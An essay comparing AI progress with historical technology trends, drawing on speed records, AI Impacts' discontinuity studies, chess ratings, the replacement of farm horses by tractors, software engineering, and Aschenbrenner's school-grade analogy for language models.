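Two crews 57 years apart reached speeds within about half a per cent of each other because gravity largely determined how fast they went. Anything that falls to Earth from very far away arrives at about √2 times orbital speed, or 11.2 kilometres per second, and a capsule returning from the moon arrives slightly slower. OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026) gives a projected speed of 11.025 kilometres per second. Better engines would not change that figure much. Beating the record by a wide margin would probably require astronauts to return from further away, such as from Mars.

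### How often progress jumps

Stine's curve is only one case. The research group AI Impacts collected many to find out how often a technology leaps ahead of its own trend and whether AI might do the same. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) calls such a leap a discontinuity and measures it in years.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation with an invented example. A quantity has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new machine now raises it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts discontinuities of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred years large. A researcher then judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for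 the jump to be meaningful, and if so calls the discontinuity robust. If a quantity stagnates for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero, because the quantity is back on its trend.

Land speed records rose fairly smoothly by this measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no record more than ten years ahead of a single straight trend. Splitting the history into several straight trends gives four jumps of 12 to 25 years, all by cars with turbojet engines. The rate of progress changed far more, from 1.8 mph a year before 1964 to 164 mph a year in 1964 and 1965.

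These jet cars, which used aircraft engines, also caused an argument about what counts as a car. When Craig Breedlove drove one at 407 mph in 1963, the record was at first unofficial, partly because the engine did not turn the wheels. In December 1964 the governing bodies agreed to accept any vehicle that runs on wheels, and no car with driven wheels has held the absolute record since.

The airspeed record jumped in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised it from 822 to 1,132 mph. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts earlier progress at 16 mph a year. At that rate, the 310 mph gain would have taken a little over 19 years, but it came less than a year after the previous record. From then until 1965, the record rose by an average of 129 mph a year.

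The Fairey's 1956 record counts as a jump only if we treat progress as linear. From 30 mph in 1903 to 822 mph in 1955, the record grew by about 6.6% a year. At that rate, the Fairey's gain equaled about five years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump. Neither a linear nor an exponential trend is obviously the wrong choice.

The choice of curve matters even more for ships. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. Grace (2020), writing for AI Impacts, noticed that the size of British warships fitted a hyperbola better, the same type of curve as the formula above. Against that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Like Stine's curve, the hyperbola rose towards infinity shortly before progress stopped. It implied infinitely large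 ships by the late 1860s, but the *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

Researchers' choice of metric can also create a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

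Transatlantic travel is the best example of how steady progress can produce a sudden change. AI Impacts found seven jumps in passenger speed. The largest, 1,465 years ahead of the trend, only reflects that Columbus crossed much faster on his second voyage than on his first. The next largest was the first non-stop flight, in 1919, which was 351 years ahead of the trend set by ships. Grace attributes this jump to range. The Wrights' aeroplane was already about as fast as a record-breaking liner of 1909, so if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time an aeroplane could fly that far, aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, and the first crossing added all of that improvement to the transatlantic record at once.

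She gives a similar account of the intercontinental missile, which in 1957 raised the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic to about 500 years ahead of its trend. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if its engines first bring it to thousands of miles an hour. Anyone who had seen that rockets were improving faster than aircraft could have predicted a jump when the rockets' range became long enough. For AI, this suggests that where a job has a minimum requirement, such as reliability, forecasters should track progress towards that requirement, because counting completed jobs will not reveal any progress until a model meets it.

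The group examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, including the first Egyptian pyramid, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Large robust jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. The group had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. Two of the trends concerned AI, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years' progress. Two trends are too few to show much, and both predate today's language models.

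Grace also found that jumps tend to accompany a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends changed rate sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress.

These counts are a poor measure of how often qualitative change happens. Penicillin made syphilis treatment much less unpleasant, but it produced no discontinuity in cases or deaths. The *Great Eastern* was a huge jump in ship size but not a new kind of vehicle. Speed could have risen by the same percentage every year up to 7.9 kilometres per second, with no discontinuity, and the first object to reach that speed would still have stayed in orbit.

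### Where the airspeed chart ends

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, responds to the common argument that AI progress will level off because all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-curves. He accepts that growth always ends, but argues that this doesn't show when it will end. The airspeed record is his example of technology that did level off. He describes the chart as three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it. The last generation, which he identifies as ramjets, reached about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and nobody had enough economic or political reason to build the next.

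Alexander thinks an informed person could have predicted this plateau. An engineer could have worked out the engine's limit, and an economist could have seen that no country would pay to exceed it. Anyone who forecasts a plateau for AI should therefore be able to say what sets the limit. For trends that nobody understands this well, he defaults to Lindy's law.

The history is more complicated than he describes. The SR-71, an American spy plane whose engines worked partly as ramjets at high speed, holds the record of 3,530 kilometres per hour, set in 1976. Nine years earlier, a rocket-powered aircraft, the X-15, had carried a pilot at 7,274 kilometres per hour. The X-15 is not on the chart because a bomber carried it into the air, and the list that AI Impacts used seems to include only aircraft that can take off under their own power. The Space Shuttle, which also had wings, returned from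 orbit at 25 times the speed of sound. The chart therefore levels off at the limit for one class of aircraft, although pilots had already flown with the next mechanism, the rocket.

Including rockets raises the highest speed that people have reached by a factor of about eleven, to nearly 40,000 kilometres per hour. This helps the optimist less than it might seem to, because that record dates from 1969 and has stood for even longer than the one without rockets. NASA's uncrewed Parker Solar Probe passes the Sun at about 690,000 kilometres per hour, although it gets most of that speed by falling towards the Sun. The top speed and the year in which progress stopped therefore depend on whether rockets and uncrewed vehicles are counted.

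Alexander has argued separately, in Astral Codex Ten, that if language models stall, a new kind of AI will probably continue from the same point at the same rate. The vehicle records cast doubt on this, because the rate changed after new methods took over. Jets took over the airspeed record in 1945, but its sharpest rise began eleven years later. The first jet car to break the land record was close to the old trend, and the pace of improvement increased about ninetyfold in the following two years. If AI followed this pattern, the first version of a new method would look unremarkable, and forecasts based on the old rate would soon be much too low. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they don't support the assumption that the rate stays the same.

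### A speedboat on the ocean

A speed record has no finishing line, but most arguments about AI are about when it will reach a particular goal. Steve Newman complained in Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, in late 2024, that people argued only about how fast AI was moving. Optimists pictured a speedboat crossing a lake, and sceptics pictured a rowing boat whose rower was getting tired. Newman suggested a speedboat crossing the Pacific, because he thought AI was advancing very quickly but still had a long way to go.

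As evidence for the distance, Newman listed tasks that nobody even asked AI to try, such as managing a room of eight-year-olds, turning round a failing team or writing a tightly plotted novel. Researchers test models on self-contained tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to train a model on. Newman imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold medals in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing, and seems about to win everything until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent, worked with a teammate or touched another competitor. The robot's medals are real, but they come from sports that suit a machine following a fixed plan.

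One reader replied that several of Newman's examples have little to do with intelligence. An AI cannot reminisce with someone's old friend because it has not seen their letters, and it cannot diagnose a failing team because nobody has let it read the team's messages. On this view, part of Newman's ocean is a lack of permission, which people could quickly grant. The objection is stronger for the reminiscing example than for the novel.

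How much the distance matters also depends on whether the boat is accelerating. If the length of task that an AI can handle doubles every three to four months, as Williams estimates, then a goal ten times as far away takes only 3.3 more doublings, or 10 to 13 months. On an exponential trend, even a large mistake about the distance changes the arrival time only a little. But this is true only if the trend measures progress toward the goal. METR's time horizon covers mostly software tasks, and a model could double its horizon many times without becoming any better at running a classroom.

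Newman expected several more breakthroughs as large as the reasoning models of 2024, and doubted that AI could lead its own development before people had made them. METR found that AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which counts against the second view, although people still direct the work. His point about neat packages has held up better, since models did badly for METR at designing new tests, a task with no answer key.

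### Limits and paying customers

Everyone agrees on what a mile per hour is, although officials in 1964 disagreed about what counted as a car. AI progress has no such agreed unit. The time horizon is probably the closest, but Fithian found that equal steps along it are not equally difficult. Without an agreed unit, two people can look at the same models and disagree about whether progress has stalled without either making a mistake.

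Engineers can also use physics to calculate a vehicle's limits before anyone builds it, using the drag on a car, the speed of an orbit or the energy of a starship, but nobody can calculate such limits for AI. The Technium argues more broadly that lasting exponential progress happens mostly in things that work better as they get smaller, such as transistors. Vehicles need more energy as they get larger and faster, so they reach limits sooner. AI resembles both, because it benefits from smaller transistors but its developers also build ever larger data centres, which need power stations.

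Vehicle speeds levelled off at least as much because of money as because of physics. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Concorde did enter service, but it carried its last passengers in 2003. In January 1973 the US government ended a programme that had already tested nuclear rocket engines on the ground. The technology was at least partly ready, but nobody had a journey that justified the cost. The engines' exhaust was nearly twice as fast as that of the best chemical rockets. By the rocket equation, doubling the exhaust speed reduces the ratio of starting mass to final mass to its square root. If a chemical rocket had to start at six times its final mass to achieve a given change of speed, a rocket with twice the exhaust speed would have to start at only about two and a half times its final mass.

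In *The Theory of Economic Development*, the economist Joseph Schumpeter remarked that the owners of stage-coaches do not, in general, build railways. New firms usually introduce the new technology, and since they have no earlier profits to spend, they have to borrow. Alexander expects today's AI companies to switch methods themselves if language models stall. Schumpeter's remark suggests that newcomers might do it instead. That would delay progress only if investors had lost interest in AI by then.

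Whether interest in further AI progress would fade depends on what that progress is worth. Concorde saved its passengers a few hours, but most travellers preferred a cheaper ticket. An AI that could do a scientist's whole job would be worth far more to its owner than one that could do half, because the owner would no longer have to employ the scientist for the rest.

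## Engines, horses and chess computers

American farmers kept horses while tractors could do only part of a horse's work, and gave them up once tractors could do all of it. Andy Jones, one of the first researchers Anthropic hired, thinks AI may take over his own work in the same way. He gave a five-minute talk about this in the summer of 2025 and published it that December as *Horses*, which describes three cases.

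His first case is steam engines, which he says date from 1700 and improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries. For the first 120 years this made no difference to horses, but he says 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. His second case is chess programs, which gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later could expect to lose 90%.

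The third case is Jones's own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at about a thousandth of what he cost.

Jones concludes that progress was steady each time but "equivalence" was sudden, as happens when one thing overtakes another. For AI, however, the steady growth he cites is in spending on data centres, which he puts at about 2% of US GDP and doubling. Unlike an Elo rating, which measures how well a program plays, spending measures what developers put in, so one cannot work out from spending alone when AI will match any human.

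### The arithmetic of being overtaken

Chess is the easiest case to check, because the Elo system converts a difference in strength into a forecast of results. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose that a program gains 50 points every year and its human opponent gains none. The program's results then change as follows:

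| Years from equality | Program's lead in points | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 before | −750 | 1% |
| 10 before | −500 | 5% |
| 5 before | −250 | 19% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 after | +250 | 81% |
| 10 after | +500 | 95% |
| 15 after | +750 | 99% |

The program gains 250 rating points from each row to the next. This raises its score by four percentage points at the top of the table, and by 31 when the two sides are nearly equal. jzhao.xyz's *Step changes from steady progress* points out that this can mislead people who have watched a rival approach slowly for years. They assume that they have just as long left, when the rival will soon overtake them.

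To see how long the crossing takes, solve the formula for d:

d = 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score))

An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 382 points, and a score of 10% means a deficit of the same size. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 763 points. At Jones's rate of 50 points a year, that is roughly 15 years, but he says it took ten. Ten years at that rate is 500 points, enough to go from 19% to 81%.

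The ratings partly support Jones. Our World in Data (2024) publishes a series that starts in 1985, as Jones's does, and uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which ranked programs by playing them against one another. At the end of 2000, the association's top program was rated 2,607, about level with a grandmaster rated 2,600. A person would have needed a rating of about 2,989 to score 90% against it. The human record is 2,882, set by Magnus Carlsen in 2014, so on these figures nobody in 2000 could have expected to score 90% against the best program.

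Jones's ten years fit much better if the human is Garry Kasparov, who was world champion for most of the 1990s and had a peak rating of 2,851. The top program was about 390 points below that rating at the end of 1998 and about 390 above it at the end of 2008. But 303 points of that gain came in 2008 alone. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes this jump partly to better software and partly to the association's move to faster computers that year. A second list, in rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, shows a gain of only 87 points for 2008. After the jump, the top rating on the Swedish list barely changed for five years. If the top program had instead gained 50 points a year from 2007, it would have reached a 90% score against Kasparov's rating in about 2013, fifteen years after 1998, as the formula implies.

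Few people who followed the ratings can have found any of this sudden. At the end of 1990 the best program had 2,138 points, 713 short of Kasparov's peak. At 50 points a year it would have caught up in early 2005, and the top program actually passed him in 2006. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers needed about 49 years in all to get from a beginner's level to beyond the best human. (The supercomputer Deep Blue did beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one close match does not show that it was the stronger player.)

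A better method could still have brought the date forward. The blog post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes running Stockfish 8, a 2016 program, with its computing power cut to what older machines could supply. On a 1997 home computer it would have played at about Kasparov's level, nearly ten years before home programs actually reached that level, around 2006. Extrapolating a steady trend therefore gives a reasonable date for when one competitor will overtake another, but a better method can make it happen years earlier.

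### How quickly the horses went

The 1920 census counted 19.8 million horses and 5.4 million mules on American farms, so Jones's figure of 25 million horses is correct only if it includes mules. The counts below also combine the two and come from *Horses and Mules*, a table that the Bureau of the Census published with the 1959 agricultural census and that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) now keeps online. The last column gives the number of animals per person in the country.

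| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | US population (millions) | Animals per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 106 | 238 |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 123 | 153 |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 132 | 106 |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 151 | 50 |
| 1959 | 3.0 | 178 | 17 |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number of animals fell by 60%, and the number per person by 67%. Jones claims a fall of 90% in those twenty years, which is wrong by either measure. He also says that 93% of the horses of 1920 disappeared "not very long after". That matches the fall per person, which is the measure his chart uses, but the fall took until 1959. Jones ends by hoping that people will get "the two decades that horses did", but farm horses had nearly four.

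There was also no sudden drop in the number of farm horses and mules during those four decades. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reported that the decline accelerated, from 44% over the twenty years to 1940 to 46% in the 1940s and 57% in the next eight years, but these are percentages of a shrinking total. The absolute decline was close to linear, with farms losing about 6.3 million animals in the 1920s, 5.0 million in the 1930s, 6.3 million in the 1940s and 4.7 million in the 1950s.

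Two other figures support Jones better than the ones he chose. The first is the number of foals born. A horse can work for many years, so the total number of horses can stay high after demand for new ones has fallen. According to USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*, the 1920 census found about 1.59 million horse and mule foals born in the previous year, and the 1930 census found about 0.58 million. Births fell by 64% in a decade when the total number of horses and mules fell by 25%. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) explain that breeders cut back sharply in the early 1920s because the price of a grown horse fell relative to the cost of raising one. They conclude that the change to tractors was much faster than a count of horses suggests.

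The second figure is for horses that did not live on farms, such as those that pulled carts in cities. Olmstead and Rhode quote an estimate that the number of these horses fell from about 2.1 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925. That 82% drop is as sudden as any change in Jones's essay.

### What tractors had to be able to do

The steam engines that Jones starts with never replaced horses on American farms. Steam tractors weighed over 30,000 pounds, sank into wet soil and could explode, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. While steam engines improved, the number of farm horses and mules rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 25.2 million in 1920, partly because farmers settled new land. The number fell after tractors switched to a different mechanism, the petrol engine.

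Even then, a better engine was not enough to replace horses. The first petrol tractors could plough, but they could not weed between rows of growing maize or cotton without crushing the crop. A farmer who grew maize still needed horses, however cheap and powerful tractors became. The Farmall, which International Harvester introduced in the mid-1920s, was light and stood high enough off the ground to pass over the plants. Farmers had less need of horses for other work once a rotating shaft let the engine drive harvesting machinery directly and rubber tyres, available from 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Olmstead and Rhode find that horses were no longer necessary on most farms by the early 1940s.

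Tractors also became cheaper to buy and run. Henry Ford cut the price of his from $625 to $395 in 1922, and in the 1930s diesel engines let farmers use a cheaper fuel. Horses had to be fed whether or not they worked, and feeding farm horses took about 22% of the country's harvested cropland. Away from the fields, cars and lorries replaced horses for carrying people and goods as surfaced roads and filling stations spread.

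Horses also became cheaper as tractors spread. By 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half its 1915 price, adjusted for inflation. Tractors freed land that had grown feed, which helped to lower crop prices and made horses cheaper to feed. Tractors thus made horses more competitive for a time, particularly in places where tractors were not yet suitable. By 1958, 38% of the remaining horses and mules were in two southern regions, up from 17% in 1920. Labour was cheap there, and many cotton and tobacco farms were too small to pay for a tractor.

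The decline was gradual because tractors, unlike a chess program with one opponent and one game to win, had to beat horses at ploughing, weeding, hauling and harvesting, on both large and small farms. Each combination of task and farm size had its own break-even point. Tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 40% in 1930, 65% in 1940 and 88% in 1950. In 1954 farms still had 4.1 million horses and mules, alongside 4.69 million tractors (Southeast AgNet, 2026). When a new technology overtakes an old one at different times in different uses, the total can change smoothly even if each user switches overnight.

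### From horses to workers

Jones's argument applies to a job to the extent that the people doing it don't improve, AI can directly replace them, and the task stays the same.

The best human chess players barely improved while programs advanced quickly. The record human rating rose by 31 points between Kasparov's peak and Carlsen's, while programs were gaining about 50 points every year. But unlike a horse, which could not drive a tractor, a worker can use AI. To overtake an accountant, an AI must therefore outperform an accountant who uses it, not just one working unaided. The accountant's results with AI will improve whenever the AI does, for as long as the accountant has something to add.

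Answering colleagues' questions is among the office tasks that AI can take over most directly, because the question and the answer are both text, but the change still took some months. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) describes Jones's chart as showing a gradual decline in answers from people and a sharp rise, beginning in October 2024, in answers from Claude. The total number of questions also grew. If all of the long-serving staff lost 80% of their questions, they were answering about 3,200 fewer a month, while Claude was answering 30,000. Roughly nine tenths of Claude's answers would then have been to questions that nobody had previously asked these colleagues. Employees evidently ask far more questions when asking takes little effort and doesn't interrupt anyone.

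Such growth in demand did not help horses. The total pulling power on American farms rose more than fourfold between 1910 and 1960, but tractors supplied all of the increase. More demand for a service is a reason for optimism about jobs only if some of the extra work still needs a person.

Readers of Jones's essay objected that people, unlike livestock, can vote, retrain, strike or refuse to use a product. This difference is important, and it means that the history of horses cannot settle how many people will be out of work. But people also chose the technology in the 1920s. Individual farmers switched to tractors because they were profitable, and the horses had no say. A self-employed translator is in the farmer's position and can keep the gains from using AI, while an employee whose manager decides whether to use it is closer to the horse's position. Chess shows that a profession need not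 end when computers overtake people, since audiences still pay to watch people play, but few customers care in the same way who fills in their tax return.

Another objection is that a job is a bundle of tasks, so a job remains even if AI does most of them. Farm records partly support this. In 1940 about four fifths of the American farms that had tractors also kept horses or mules, mostly because tractors could not yet do some tasks. By 1954 only about a third did. Once tractors could do the last important task, most of these farmers stopped keeping horses within a few years. How long a worker keeps a job therefore depends on the task that is hardest to automate, and the average difficulty of the tasks is a poor guide.

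Adoption also tends to lag behind ability. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A travel-booking agent, for example, has to learn from real failures, which take time to collect, and customers may not want to be the test subjects. Tractors spread slowly for similar reasons, and the Depression slowed them further. One reply is that software can reach people who already have computers without new factories or roads. Claude took over most of Jones's questions in six months. But Anthropic makes Claude, and its staff had good reason to try it and could fix what went wrong, so most employers will probably take longer.

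### Software engineers

Software engineering is a good test of Jones's argument, because models improved at it early and firms adopted them quickly. In 2025 many people in the industry expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all of the code. In September 2026 the Substack account aisnakeoil, which is sceptical of claims that AI will bring abrupt change, reported that many companies and teams had more or less reached that point and that neither prediction had come true. Firms still needed engineers. They released software moderately faster, but it was unclear whether users were better off, and problems with code quality, long-term maintenance and staff burnout were growing.

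So one task flipped within about a year while the occupation was rearranged around it. Some arithmetic shows why that could happen. If writing code takes up a share s of an engineer's time, and AI reduces that time to nothing, then each engineer can do

1 / (1 − s)

times as much as before. If s is a third, the gain is 50%, which would count as moderate, and any time spent checking the AI's code makes it smaller. The rest of the job includes finding out what customers need, choosing a design and taking responsibility when the software fails. One programmer who replied to Jones's essay said that writing code comes so late in the process that perfect, instant code would still leave a full-time job.

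The aisnakeoil account expects this to continue. It predicts that people will give AI any task they understand well enough to specify, and will keep the essential but hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. On this view, even fully automating the specifiable tasks in most office jobs would not cause a sudden change.

The same formula shows how that prediction could fail. When AI handles half of the work, an engineer's output doubles; at 90% it is ten times as high, and at 99% a hundred times. Steady progress through an engineer's tasks would therefore bring modest gains for years and then enormous ones, and demand for software would have to grow just as fast to keep the same number of engineers busy. The outcome depends on whether the remaining work is permanently out of reach or is like weeding between rows of maize, which tractors could not do until someone designed one that could.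 METR found that models still do poorly on work that calls for judgement, which is some evidence for the first possibility, but it concerns only the models of 2026.

The account gives no figures for employment or hiring, and firms that keep their current engineers may still be hiring fewer new ones. On American farms, the number of foals fell by nearly two thirds in a decade when the number of horses and mules fell by only a quarter. A decline in engineering jobs would probably also appear first in junior hiring, well before it much reduced the total number of engineers.

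## From preschooler to expert: AI as a pupil moving up through school

Chess ratings measure how far one player is behind another, but no such scale compares AI in general with people. The best-known substitute is the school grade. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, used it to rate three of the company's language models in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He put GPT-2 (2019) at roughly the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) at that of an elementary schooler, and GPT-4 (2023) at that of a smart high-schooler. He expected another jump of the same size by the end of 2027, which would probably take AI past people with doctorates.

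In this analogy, incremental gains produce qualitative change. A child learns a little every day and can eventually do things, such as algebra or research, that she could not do at all when she was four.

Aschenbrenner chose the grades by asking what would have impressed people in a child of that age. GPT-2 could write a semi-coherent story about unicorns if someone selected a good attempt, but it could barely count to five. GPT-3 could correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic. GPT-4 could write and debug programs, and it scored higher than most high-schoolers on their exams. He called such comparisons "difficult and flawed" but thought this one was still informative.

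### Counting factors of ten

The forecast itself comes from computing power. Aschenbrenner counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and adds up two kinds of growth. One is the amount of computation that developers use to train a model. The other is the efficiency of their methods, since a method that gets the same result from a tenth of the computation is worth another factor of ten. He calls the combined quantity effective compute. His estimates, in factors of ten, are:

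| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to 2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 |

His best guess is that effective compute will grow about 100,000-fold, or five factors of ten, in the second period. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a company with that much more effective compute could train it again in about a minute. Five factors of ten is also close to the middle of the range for the earlier period, so he expects an equally large jump in ability.

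That guess is at the high end of his own figures. He estimates that computation and efficiency each grow by about half a factor of ten a year, which makes four factors of ten in four years. To reach five, a company would need the computing cluster costing over $100 billion, which he calls plausible, not just the one costing tens of billions, which he calls very likely.

Aschenbrenner gives no ages, but we need them to check the analogy. Suppose a preschooler is four and a smart high-schooler is seventeen. AI then aged thirteen years in four, which fits his remark that it develops at about three times the speed of a child. It also gained about two and a half years of schooling per factor of ten. Five more factors would take the pupil to 29, when many researchers have recently finished a doctorate. Three, the low end of his range, would take it only to 24, the age of a graduate student rather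 than an expert.

He left another source of progress out of the sum because he found it too hard to measure. He calls it "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps, for example by letting a model work through a problem in steps or use other software. He cites METR tests in which GPT-4 completed 5% of tasks in its raw form, 20% with the further training it had on release, and nearly 40% after later improvements. He expected more unhobbling to turn chatbots into something like remote workers.

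He also expected the usefulness of AI to rise much less smoothly than its ability. Firms have to rearrange their work to get much out of an intermediate model, but they could simply hand tasks to one that works like a new colleague. They might still be adapting to the intermediate models when the better one arrived, and its economic value would then come as a jump. This argument relies on a threshold in ability and doesn't depend on the comparison with school grades.

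### How much schooling a factor of ten buys

The forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of schooling. Three grades are too few to test this. GPT-3 had about two factors of ten more effective compute than GPT-2, and GPT-4 had between two and a half and four more than GPT-3. If GPT-3 was like a six-year-old, the gain per factor of ten rose from one year of schooling in the first step to more than three in the second. If GPT-3 was like an eleven-year-old, the gain fell from three and a half years to fewer than two. Both are elementary-school ages, so the grades are consistent with either faster or slower progress per factor of ten.

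Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*. They tested Pythia, a family of eight openly available models of different sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order. One test was a version of Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test in which people work out the missing item in a pattern. The smallest model, with 70 million adjustable numbers, got 19% right. A model about six times as large got 61%, one nearly seven times as large again got 76%, and the largest, another four times as large, also got 76%. Because the models were all trained on the same text, the computation needed to train them grew roughly in line with their size, so multiplying the computation raised scores far more among the smaller models than among the larger ones.

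Aschenbrenner could answer that percentages are the wrong scale. He argues that a steady trend almost always appears once someone chooses a suitable measure, and he cites one on which coding ability rose smoothly as computation grew a millionfold. That is good evidence that ability can be predicted from computation, but it doesn't show how many years of school a given rise corresponds to.

Children also grow a year older every year whatever is spent on them, but on the ages above, each further year of AI schooling requires about two and a half times as much effective compute as the year before. Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute will grow more than ten-billion-fold this decade. He accepts that this pace cannot last, because companies cannot keep multiplying what they spend and chips can become specialised for AI only once. He therefore expects progress to slow sharply after the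 early 2030s, and concedes that if AGI has not come within five to ten years "it might be a long way out".

### Was GPT-4 a high-schooler?

A forecast that starts from the wrong grade will also end on the wrong one. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, listed GPT-4's grade as the first of several "leaps of faith" in the essays. The models of the day could not reliably drive, do sums with long numbers or deal with a car dealership's customers, all of which high-schoolers could do. A typical high-schooler can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but most people would trust one not to invent court cases for a legal brief or recommend glue for thickening pizza sauce. In Kannegieter's view, putting human and machine intelligence on the same axis hides these differences.

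Other parts of Kannegieter's case have held up poorly, including the claim that language models can't reason. The evidence for it included GPT-4's failure at arithmetic with five-digit numbers and a best score of 43% on a set of abstract puzzles where people averaged 84%, but in 2026 models were helping to prove famous conjectures. The objection to giving models a school grade still holds, because it was about their mixture of strengths and weaknesses, which is even stranger in later models.

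Aschenbrenner had already conceded that GPT-4 was uneven. He blamed most of its failures on hobbling and wrote that the raw intelligence was "(mostly) there". Critics have pointed out that no test result can then lower GPT-4's grade from high-schooler, because any failure can be blamed on hobbling. The grade therefore describes GPT-4 with its hobbling removed, a model that did not exist in 2024. The repairs were real, though, as METR's figures show, and within months OpenAI had released a model that reasoned at length before answering.

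The case for assigning AI a school grade rested mostly on exam scores, which may not mean the same for a model as for a child. By Aschenbrenner's own account, the best model by mid-2022 got half the questions right on a set of hard problems from high-school mathematics competitions, while a computer science doctoral student who didn't much like mathematics had scored about 40%. The model outscored a graduate student in a year when Aschenbrenner's scale placed AI between elementary school and high school.

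Tests designed for small children are just as hard to interpret. In *KiVA*, Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) made puzzles that a three-year-old can solve. Each shows a familiar object before and after it changes in colour, size or number, or is rotated or reflected. The child says what kind of thing changed, then how it changed, and then picks the picture in which a different object changes in the same way. The researchers gave ten puzzles each to 42 children aged three to five, and also tested 250 adults and four AI models.

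The models were good at naming what had changed, and three of them beat the children at this for colour and rotation. They were worse at describing how it had changed, and worse again at applying the change to a new object. The best model, OpenAI's o1, did worse than the children at applying reflections and changes in number. Telling the models the correct rule in advance helped little. o1's pattern of errors resembled people's difficulties, with more mistakes on the puzzles that children got wrong and adults took longer to solve.

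Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and their scores are now out of date. *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge* (jsalvasoler, October 2025) describes the runner-up in a public KiVA competition. The network has 22.7 million adjustable numbers, less than a third as many as the smallest Pythia model. The contestant trained it on about 1.3 million examples, nearly all computer-generated, and it scored 100% on the easy level, which is based on the children's puzzles.

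A four-year-old with that score could also hold a conversation and put on her shoes, while the network can only compare pairs of pictures. Children who can do one thing at a given age can usually do many others, so teachers can use a child's test result to infer abilities they did not test. The same inference would be wrong for the network. General-purpose models can do far more than this network, but their developers train them hardest on problems with checkable answers, which make up most exams.

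### The order in which abilities arrive

A school grade is a useful summary because children learn most things in roughly the same order. Some evidence suggests that language models do too, for part of their training. Shah and colleagues could test 154 snapshots of each Pythia model, taken during training, for a total of 1,232. Besides the pattern puzzles, the tests covered grammar, comparing the sizes of numbers, and knowing that a sparrow is a more typical bird than a penguin.

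The models improved very little at first. Most of their development happened between about 100 million and 20 billion tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide text. They improved at grammar mainly between 250 million and 7 billion tokens, and at pattern puzzles mainly between 1 billion and 20 billion. Children likewise pick up language before they start school and keep getting better at abstract reasoning through adolescence.

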